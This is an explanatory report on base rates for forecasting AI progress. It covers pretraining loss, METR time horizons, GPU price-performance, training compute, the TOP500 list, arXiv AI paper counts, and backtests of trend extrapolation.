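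*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes one at the later rate. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

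The steeper line covers only about nine months, so it is an unreliable base rate for the next few years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the raw loss would understate progress around 2024. That would make the early line too flat and exaggerate the acceleration, though it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

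A more basic limitation is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the Epoch index rose by 27 points. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from letting models reason before answering. Someone who tracked only the loss would have wrongly concluded that AI barely improved from 2023 to 2025.

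### How much the horizons depend on the tasks

METR's estimates are least certain for the best models, which forecasters care about most. When a model completes nearly every task in the suite, a few long tasks determine where its curve crosses 50%. METR's interval for one model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap equal to 13 months of progress if time horizons double every 3.6 months. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using at the time.

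Running each task more times would not narrow the intervals much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model either passed all its attempts at a task or failed all of them, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Adding more long tasks would narrow the intervals, but this is expensive because having two people try each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon because it draws on many models, most of which have horizons well within the range of task lengths in the suite.

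The human times are uncertain as well. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate. Ignoring failed human attempts also biases the times, because the people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, for instance because METR recruited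 stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Critics also object that the tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR has replied by estimating horizons in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differed widely in length and the data were poorer. METR also reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Its November update included some work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

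*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A large gap isn't surprising, because the comparison is between an extrapolation and a measurement, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. A constant gap also would not change the doubling time. But Naam finds the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October 2026. If that continues, METR's growth rate will be a poor guide to how fast AI improves at ordinary research work, even if it is accurate for METR's tasks.

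### Whether any scale has equal units

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, require such a scale, so the objection would hold even with perfect data. Existing measures can rank models, but a small step on a benchmark may be an enormous gain in what a model can do, or the reverse.

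Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85), and that a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons growing 7.6-fold a year. The same progress is therefore linear on their scale and exponential when measured by time horizon, and the data give no reason to treat either as the true measure of capability.

Nguyen and Fithian show that the objection also applies to time horizons, even though an hour is a fixed unit. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

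Many forecasts don't require each unit of a measure to represent the same amount of capability. For example, whether any model's 50% horizon will pass 100 hours by a certain date has a definite answer, however much capability an hour represents. Expert panels and Ajeya Cotra have answered similar questions. A trend in the measure is a legitimate base rate for such questions as long as it has been regular. Lewis's argument applies when someone infers what a model at 100 hours, or at a loss of 0.70, will be able to do. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the record gives little basis for predicting which ones. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

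## Hardware price-performance and training compute

Forecasters follow hardware price-performance and training compute as well as measures of finished models, such as benchmark scores, time horizons and pretraining loss. Price-performance is the computing speed a dollar buys, and it has grown by roughly a third to a half each year. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and for the leading language models it has grown about fivefold each year.

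### Operations, precision and prices

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that a computer stores with a fixed number of significant digits. Manufacturers rate a chip by how many of these operations it could perform each second if it were never idle. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 1,000 seconds contributes 10¹⁸ operations.

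Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three. Physics simulations often need 64 bits because rounding errors build up, but neural networks work well with 16 or fewer. Chips perform low-precision operations faster, so a chip's speed is hard to interpret without knowing the precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds and notes that modern training usually runs at lower precision and therefore faster.

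To compare prices from different years, analysts restate them in the dollars of a single year. If consumer prices have risen 25% since a chip sold for $10,000, its inflation-adjusted price is $12,500. No price index exists specifically for AI goods, so Our World in Data uses US consumer prices, which reflect what else the buyer could have bought with the money.

### Graphics processors from 2006 to 2021

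Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Before 2022, estimates of how long their price-performance took to double ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. In 2022, Epoch AI tried to resolve this disagreement by merging two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. All but one of the study's trends below use 32-bit speeds.

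| Trend | Chips | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 (2.24 to 2.72) | 33% |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54 to 3.13) | 40% |
| Best price-performance each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54 to 3.52) | 26% |
| All GPUs with 16-bit speeds | 91 | 2.30 (1.69 to 3.62) | 35% |
| Moore's law | – | 2 | 41% |

The overall figure almost matched the 2.5 years that Ajeya Cotra assumed in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. The machine-learning chips appeared to improve faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that laboratories had simply started buying better GPUs. They recommended about 2.5 years as the underlying rate and considered anything below two years or above three implausible.

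Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. Comparing it with price-performance works only if speed per dollar rises in step with transistor density. Small differences in doubling time add up. Over 15 years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 180-fold, while one that doubles every 2.46 years grows 68-fold. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, holds that GPU performance improves 25-fold every five years. That is 90% a year, far above any rate in Epoch's data.

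### AI chips from 2023 to 2025

In 2026 Epoch AI published a new series covering 24 AI chips. It differs from the older study in what it averages. For each quarter, the researchers added up the computing performance of all the chips sold and divided it by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ),

where i runs over the 24 chips. A chip's performance is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones therefore gets the same rating in both formats.

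In a fitted exponential trend, average performance per dollar grows 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was uneven from quarter to quarter. The table gives each quarter's average performance per dollar, relative to an H100 (Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023) at its 2025 price, and the share of spending that went to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

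| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Mid-2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Mid-2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Price-performance grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Older chips barely became cheaper. Epoch estimates that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 to $26,000 in two years. The 49% growth rate is an average of these two very different periods, so someone predicting price-performance a year ahead needs to know whether a new generation is about to ship in volume. The 90% interval probably understates the uncertainty, because it comes from resampling 12 quarters that contain only one change of generation.

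The series ends in late 2025 because Epoch's sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete, so it can't show whether the 2026 memory-chip shortage changed the price of a unit of AI computing.

### Why the newer rate may not be an acceleration

Over three years, a doubling time of 2.46 years multiplies performance per dollar by about 2.3, while growth of 49% a year multiplies it by about 3.3. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from the curve fitting. The actual average rose 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, which are 2.75 years apart, compared with 2.2-fold under the older trend. The fitted line is steeper than the actual rise because it starts well below the true figure for early 2023.

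The two studies also measure speed differently. Nvidia and its competitors have added circuits specialised for low-precision AI arithmetic, and a 32-bit rating misses much of that gain. Epoch AI gives one comparison using the newer measure over a longer period. The GB300, a Blackwell chip that began selling in volume in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016. Over nine years that is also about 49% a year. Two chips from one company can't establish a trend, but the match suggests that the newer rate is higher more because speed is measured differently than because progress has recently accelerated. However, the 2022 study found similar rates for 16-bit and 32-bit speeds, though its interval for 16-bit was wide enough to include a doubling time of 1.7 years.

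The two sources also measure prices differently. The older study used list prices and describes no adjustment for inflation. The newer series uses estimates of what buyers actually paid, adjusted for inflation. Without the inflation adjustment, its growth rate would be 45%.

The two series also weight chips differently. The 2022 study counted each GPU model once, regardless of how many units it sold. In the newer series, the average can rise without any chip improving, because buyers switch to different chips. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, took about a tenth of spending in early 2025 and had disappeared from the data by the end of the year. Leaving it out raises the early-2025 average by 9%, so some of the later growth reflects trade policy.

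Chips that companies make for their own use further complicate the comparison. Google and Amazon mostly did not sell theirs, so Epoch priced them near manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar. This pricing inflates the overall level of performance per dollar but probably not its growth, because Nvidia's A100, H100/H200 and Blackwell chips alone improved 2.8-fold over the period, slightly more than the full set.

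The closest match in the 2022 study is its group of machine-learning GPUs, whose interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years includes 1.7. In an analysis of training times, Epoch AI used a different estimate of price-performance growth, 35% a year (1.25 to 1.47 times), which is close to the old overall rate. For a forecast several years ahead, a range of 30% to 50% a year is easier to defend than assuming that growth has permanently moved to 49%.

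### How training compute has grown

The compute used in a training run is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40% of it would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about eight times as many.

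Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Among the five largest models at each date, training compute has grown about 10,000-fold over that period. The 90% interval for the growth rate is four to six times a year, which compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold over three years. The interval for price-performance compounds to between 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold over the same span.

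The rate also depends on the models and dates one chooses. Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year across AI models of all kinds since 2010. Its study of frontier models left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their training compute for simulated games. Including just these two makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

Epoch AI estimated a separate trend for each component since 2018 to find out where the growth came from. The shares of growth below are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the components are multiplied together.

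| Component | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

Multiplying the three gives growth of 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than the 4.2 times that Epoch measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one component. The fraction of peak speed that chips achieve may also have risen slightly, but only 22 models had usable figures.

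Price-performance improves more slowly than chip speed because each new generation also tends to cost more. The GB300's inflation-adjusted price is about 5.5 times that of the P100. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, compute per dollar must be growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which is close to the estimates of price-performance growth. Higher spending then accounts for almost four fifths of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. This includes spending on longer training runs, because a company that uses its chips for an extra month pays for that month.

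### Limits on longer runs and larger budgets

Developers have a reason not to keep lengthening their runs. A company that waits before starting can use better chips and better training methods. Suppose it must finish by a fixed date and cannot change its chips or methods after it starts. If these improvements multiply the useful work it can do per month by g each year, a run of T years achieves work proportional to

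T × g^(−T),

which is greatest when T = 1 / ln g. In its analysis of training times, Epoch AI assumes that better methods contribute a factor of 3 a year and better hardware 1.35. With g = 4.05, the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the researchers give a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If they then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but their budgets would then have to rise even faster.

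Training budgets are harder to predict than price-performance. Price-performance reflects engineering across a whole industry, and Epoch AI's estimates of its growth for different groups of chips over nearly two decades all lie between 26% and 49% a year. Budgets can change abruptly because they are set by a few companies, whose decisions depend on their revenue and investors. Epoch estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since. According to Epoch's *Our latest work* (2026), spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

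Spending also has a ceiling, although nobody knows when companies will reach it. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the world's supply of AI computing grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. A run that takes 3% of the supply today would take 96% in five years. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories still use a minority of the world's AI computing, so they can grow faster than the total. Once they use most of it, they can keep growing at the same rate only if total production accelerates, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The past growth rate is therefore a reasonable guide for the next year or two but a poor one for the next decade.

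### The TOP500 list

Some forecasting questions about computing power instead use the combined speed of the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list. The organisers have published the list twice a year since 1993. They rank machines by measured speed on High Performance Linpack, a standard test that involves solving a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The combined speed is easy to check and has a long history, which makes it attractive for forecasting.

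TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts the combined performance of the supercomputers on its list at 18.73 exaflop/s (10¹⁸ operations a second) in June 2026, up from 14.99 six months earlier. A new Chinese machine, LineShine, contributed 2.20 exaflop/s, or 59% of the increase. By November the total had risen another 4.4%, to 19.57, according to the Russian publisher Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems on the November list, the fewest ever. The total grew 31% over the full year, whereas extrapolating from the first half alone would have predicted about 56%, and from the second half about 9%.

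The list is a poor guide to AI computing partly because its test uses 64-bit arithmetic. On a separate test that allows lower precision, LineShine falls from first place to fourth. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, ranks 21st on the main list but runs 24 times as fast on the lower-precision test as on the 64-bit one. LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast.

Many AI machines are also missing from the list, because owners choose whether to submit a result. Открытые системы cites an Epoch AI estimate that five large US technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, yet only one of the ten fastest machines on the list, Microsoft's Eagle, belongs to any of them. Eagle has about 14,400 H100 chips, judging by its listed core count. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the AI data center of Musk's SpaceX in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s,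 or about 100 Eagles. All 500 listed machines together are about 35 times as fast as Eagle on the 64-bit test. Comparing H100 equivalents with 64-bit speed is crude, but it suggests that Colossus 2 has about three times the AI capacity of the entire list.

The list includes some of the same hardware. The Next Platform (2025) calculated that 21 machines combining Intel processors with Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 chips supplied 47% of the 64-bit capacity that new entries added in November 2025. But a forecaster who used the list's 31% annual growth as a base rate for AI computing would have predicted far too little growth, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 150% a year.

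## Counts of AI papers on arXiv

The number of AI papers on arXiv measures how much researchers write about AI systems, whereas hardware and spending records track what goes into them. Forecasters like the count because its history is long and public. Authors had submitted 2,980,812 papers in all subjects by 12 March 2026, according to arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026). Moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they don't peer-review it, so most papers appear within days.

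### Categories, cross-lists and keywords

Authors file each paper under one primary category and can cross-list it in others. The three computer science categories that matter most for AI are machine learning (cs.LG), artificial intelligence (cs.AI) and "computation and language" (cs.CL), which includes most research on language models. arXiv's index page *Computer Science* defines cs.AI as all areas of AI except those with their own category, such as machine learning, vision and language. As a primary category, cs.AI is therefore much narrower than its name.

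Counts of AI papers on arXiv differ depending on whether cross-listed papers are counted more than once. For example, arXiv's *Authors and titles for 2025* lists a January 2025 paper on the robustness of language models with cs.CL as its primary category and cross-lists it in cs.AI, cs.LG and the category for cryptography and security. A count by primary category includes this paper once, while adding up the full listings for cs.AI, cs.CL and cs.LG counts it three times. MoClaw, a company blog that tracks these three categories, acknowledges the double counting and says its totals measure attention to each category, not the number of unique papers.

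arXiv's category listings don't state whether their totals include cross-lists, but the numbers imply that they do. The first 50 entries for cs.AI in *Authors and titles for 2026* all have cs.AI as their primary category, and they are spread over the first 1,522 papers of January, about one paper in 30. arXiv receives roughly 25,000 papers a month, so only about 800 a month would have cs.AI as their primary category. The listing has 19,667 entries up to about 10 May, or some 4,600 a month. Most of them must be cross-lists.

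A keyword search doesn't rely on categories, so it can find AI papers filed under medicine or physics, but the count depends on which words authors use. The blog Shape of Code counted the share of abstracts that contain "LLM" or "large language model" and found that it peaked or leveled off towards the end of 2025. Interest in the subject may have stopped growing, or authors may have started writing about "agents" instead.

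### Growth since 2015

arXiv's longest consistent record covers computer science as a whole. The table uses the totals in *Article statistics for 2019*, *Article statistics for 2020*, *Article statistics for 2022* and *Article statistics for 2025*. The cross-lists here are papers whose primary category lies outside computer science.

| Year | Computer science papers | Cross-lists from other fields | Growth in papers a year since previous row |
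|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 46,514 | 8,547 | – |
| 2020 | 59,288 | 12,154 | 20% to 27% |
| 2022 | 70,084 | 11,907 | 9% |
| 2025 | 136,823 | 15,395 | 25% |

The growth rate for 2020 is a range because arXiv's past totals change. The 2019 total comes from a 2024 version of the page, and a later version lists about 6% more papers for January and February 2019. If the counts for the other months of 2019 rose by the same percentage, growth in 2020 was about 20%.

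The arXiv listing for October 2015 has 1,593 computer science entries. October 2025 had 13,732 papers, or 15,239 with cross-lists, so growth averaged 24% or 25% a year, depending on whether the 2015 figure includes cross-lists. Growth was roughly 30% to 35% a year until October 2019 and about 20% a year after that. It seems to have sped up after 2022, but the slow years just before are a poor baseline because the pandemic probably brought some papers forward into 2020.

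The number of new machine learning papers has grown more slowly than that of computer science papers as a whole in recent years. paulgp, an economist who writes on Substack, counted new papers by original submission date and found that machine learning grew 18% a year from 2022 to 2024 and at the same rate from 2024 to 2026. arXiv's own listings for cs.LG, its machine learning category, show roughly the same growth, though single months are noisy. Entries rose 10% between May 2023 and May 2024, from 3,436 to 3,770, and 20% a year between January 2023 and January 2026, from 1,979 to 3,460. Machine learning may have grown more slowly than the rest of computer science partly because some authors now file work on language models under cs.CL, which had 23,690 entries in 2025.

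The cs.AI listings contain 4,912 entries for October 2025 and 4,580 for July 2026. July is usually a quieter month, and in 2025 computer science as a whole received 21% fewer papers in July than in October. If cs.AI followed the same seasonal pattern, it would have had about 3,880 entries in July 2025, and the July 2026 count is 18% higher than that. The same adjustment gives growth of 21% for January to early May.

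These rates are much lower than the best-known estimate. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) found that the monthly number of papers in arXiv's AI and machine learning categories had been doubling about every 23 months, which is 44% a year by the formula in the first section. The paper used this growth to motivate a method for predicting which research topics scientists would combine next. At 18% a year, machine learning papers take 4.2 years to double, and at 25% a year, computer science papers take 3.1. Doubling every 23 months would have tripled the number of papers over the three years from 2022, but computer science papers roughly doubled and machine learning papers rose by about two thirds. Forecasters on Metaculus also overestimated paper counts.

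### An apparent doubling in physics

In early 2026, Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, reported that papers in high-energy theory, a branch of particle physics, had nearly doubled within a year. Woit, who writes a blog on physics and mathematics, had been expecting AI agents to flood the field with mediocre papers. But arXiv's advanced search dates each paper by its most recent version unless the user chooses otherwise. After a commenter pointed this out, Woit repeated the search with original submission dates:

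| Period | By latest version | Change | By original submission | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 780 to 1,192 | +53% | 815 to 855 | +5% |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 659 to 1,137 | +73% | 544 to 617 | +13% |
| 1–15 February 2025 to 1–15 February 2026 | 333 to 581 | +74% | 276 to 311 | +13% |

The error always makes the latest months look busy. If an archive received exactly 800 papers a month and every paper was revised once, six months later, a search by date of latest version would find 1,600 papers in each of the last six months: 800 new ones not yet revised and 800 older ones just revised. Each earlier month would show only 800, because the papers first submitted that month would now have a later date. The search would show a doubling even though the archive wasn't growing. The same search a year later would show the same doubling in the six months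 before it.

In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang used Anthropic's Claude Code to reproduce both sets of numbers and extend them back to 2018. Chang also ran the searches for cs.AI and reported in a comment to Woit that the pile-up of revised papers at recent dates was even clearer there. A forecaster who takes a base rate for AI papers from the default search would therefore make the same mistake.

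The corrected figures still show a 13% rise for January and February. Woit considered this a signal of two to three standard deviations, which is interesting but not conclusive. For January alone, the rise was 73 papers, and random variation in counts of this size has a standard deviation of about 34.

### Deadlines and acceptance rules

Conference deadlines cause large swings in monthly paper counts within a year. Authors often post a paper at about the time they submit it to a conference, and two of the largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, usually have deadlines in May and late September. In 2025, the monthly number of computer science papers rose from 8,432 in January to 13,037 in May, fell to 10,779 in August and peaked at 13,732 in October. In 2020, when NeurIPS moved its deadline to early June, June had more papers than May, unlike in 2019, 2022 and 2025. The swing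 can be even larger in machine learning, where the October 2023 listing had almost twice as many entries as the January one. Comparing the same month in different years removes most of this effect if the deadlines don't change.

Changes in what arXiv accepts are harder to correct for. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It said that language models had made such papers quick to write and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month.

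The new rule should have reduced the count, but the monthly totals don't clearly show a reduction. Computer science papers fell 17% from October to November 2025, slightly more than in 2019, 2020 and 2022, when they fell by between 4% and 16%. By December they were 21% below October, a smaller drop than the 28% in 2022. The seasonal decline varies so much from year to year that it could hide the loss of several hundred papers a month.

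The totals also leave out rejected papers. In a comment on Woit's post, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that rejections probably rise along with submissions, so the published count shows only a small part of any surge in submissions. The *wrap of 2025* (2025) from engrXiv, a smaller archive, describes a sudden influx of papers that sounded technical but made no sense on inspection, after which its moderators declined about half of all submissions. Moderators can also change a category's count by reclassifying papers. The mathematician John Baez reported that arXiv had moved some suspected AI-written papers from category theory to general mathematics.

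### Papers written with language models

The best estimates of how much text on arXiv comes from language models come from analyzing many papers together. *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often particular words appear in text known to be written by people and by a model, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched each month's abstracts. It estimated that 17.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts came from a model by February 2024, and a later version of the study raised the estimate to about 22% by September 2024. The share is probably much higher now.

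The method can't show whether a model wrote the paper or only polished its English. Detectors that check one text at a time have the same problem. Woit ran two paragraphs of a suspicious physics paper through an online detector, which rated them 84% and 87% likely to be AI-generated. The physicist Alessandro Strumia replied that such a result means little because many authors use AI to correct their grammar.

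Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that researchers who appeared to have started using language models posted about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable researchers who had not. The comparison depends on detecting language model use from researchers' writing. Even if the detection is accurate, the tools may not have caused the difference, since people may start using them just when they have a lot to write up.

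An increase of that size would be hard to see in the totals. If between a fifth and a half of authors adopted the tools and each wrote a third more, the total would see a one-time rise of 7% to 17%. Spread over two years, that adds roughly three to eight percentage points to annual growth. paulgp found changes in this range in other fields. Between 2022–2024 and 2024–2026, annual growth rose from 14% to 19% in economics, from 9% to 14% in statistics, and from 5% to 9% in working papers at the National Bureau of Economic Research. Only affiliated economists can post working papers there, which makes it more likely that the same people were writing more.

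Growth in machine learning papers, where paulgp had expected the largest jump, didn't change. The tools might have kept it at 18% when it would otherwise have slowed, but we can't test this from the counts alone. The evidence so far supports a modest increase in some fields and rules out a doubling in machine learning up to early 2026.

### What a paper count measures

A paper count mainly reflects how many people work on a subject and how much they write, and is a poor measure of what AI systems can do. Computer science papers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while training compute for the largest language models grew fivefold each year, or about 125-fold in three years. A paper on a new training method counts the same as one on a routine application of an old method, and companies often publish few details of how they built their best models.

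The number of papers can rise while fewer are worth reading. Kevin Zhou, a physicist who commented on Woit's post, noticed a sharp drop in interesting papers before noticing any rise in volume. In Zhou's specialty, obviously poor AI-generated papers increased from about one a month to one a week during 2025.

The count of AI papers reflects the attention and labour going into the field, and it has grown fairly regularly. Growth of about 20% is a reasonable starting point for forecasting next year's total in machine learning or cs.AI. The forecasting question has to specify the category, how cross-listed papers are counted and which date counts, because each of these can change the answer by more than a year's growth.

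## How well extrapolating a trend would have done

A backtest measures how well a forecasting rule would have worked in the past. The analyst chooses a past date, hides all later data, fits the rule to the rest and compares its prediction with what happened. Suppose someone at the end of 2022 wanted to predict how many computer science papers arXiv would receive in 2025. The yearly count had risen by about half, from 46,514 in 2019 to 70,084 in 2022. Another rise of the same percentage would have given about 105,600. The actual number was 136,823, so this forecast would have been 23% too low, and a forecast of no change would have been 49% too low.

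The result of a single backtest depends heavily on its dates, so analysts prefer to repeat the test from many starting points and on many series. An analyst who has seen the outcome can also, even without meaning to, pick the curve, starting year or set of series that happened to work. Forecasts published before the outcome avoid this problem, but there are far fewer of them.

### Steady drift and random shocks

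Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran thousands of backtests on the costs of technologies, most of them unrelated to AI. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady drift plus random shocks:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t,

where y_t is the log cost in year t, μ the average yearly change and n_t a random shock with standard deviation K. With a K of 0.1, the yearly change in cost is within about ten percentage points of its average in two years out of three.

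In this model, an unusually good or bad year has a permanent effect. Extending a fitted trend line instead assumes that the series will return to the line. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, extending the trend line gives 170 on 1 January 2027, whereas starting from the record of 162.5 at the end of August 2026 and adding four months of growth at the trend's rate gives about 167. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

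If the forecaster estimates μ from the last m years of data and predicts τ years ahead, the variance of the error in the log cost is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term grows because each future year adds a new shock. The second comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which the forecast repeats every year. With 15 years of data, the second term makes up a quarter of the variance five years ahead and half of it 15 years ahead. The forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same data. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is then (m − 1)/(m − 3) times as large, which is 17% larger with 15 years of data and twice as large with five.

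To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, computer memory, household appliances, beer and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly. For each of the other 53 they estimated the drift from five yearly changes, predicted the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved the window forward a year and started again. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

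The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The researchers attribute this to shocks that carry over, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they assumed that 63% of each year's shock recurs in the following year, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly every horizon. The match is weaker evidence because they chose 63% to produce it, though it is still notable that a single number worked across 20 horizons. Direct estimates from the individual histories averaged only about 25%, which was too low to explain the errors.

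The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slower than predicted.

The choice of technologies probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would have been. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether its cost was falling. They could therefore have excluded a technology whose cost fell for a decade and then rose again, although a forecaster working before the rise would have had no reason to exclude it.

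Forecasts that take production into account usually use Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with forecasts that use only the passage of time, and found that when one predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

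### A five-year range for price-performance

The same formula applies to computing speed per dollar, because a rise in speed per dollar is a fall in the cost of a given speed. Epoch AI's 2022 trend for all GPUs, based on 15 years of chips, was growth of 33% a year, or 0.281 in logarithms. Epoch did not publish a yearly volatility, so the K of 0.2 used here is illustrative. It is plausible because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, and their fitted relationship gives about 0.20 at this growth rate.

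Five years ahead, the central forecast is e^(0.281 × 5), a gain of about 4.1 times. The standard deviation of the error is

0.2 × √(5 + 25/15) = 0.52.

Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by e^0.52, or 1.68, gives a 68% band of 2.4 to 6.8 times. The band widens if shocks carry over or if the volatility is higher:

| Assumptions | 68% band after five years |
|---|---|
| K = 0.2, independent shocks | 2.4 to 6.8 times |
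| K = 0.2, 63% of each shock recurs | 2.1 to 8.0 times |
| K = 0.38 (the volatility of DRAM memory chips), independent shocks | 1.5 to 10.9 times |

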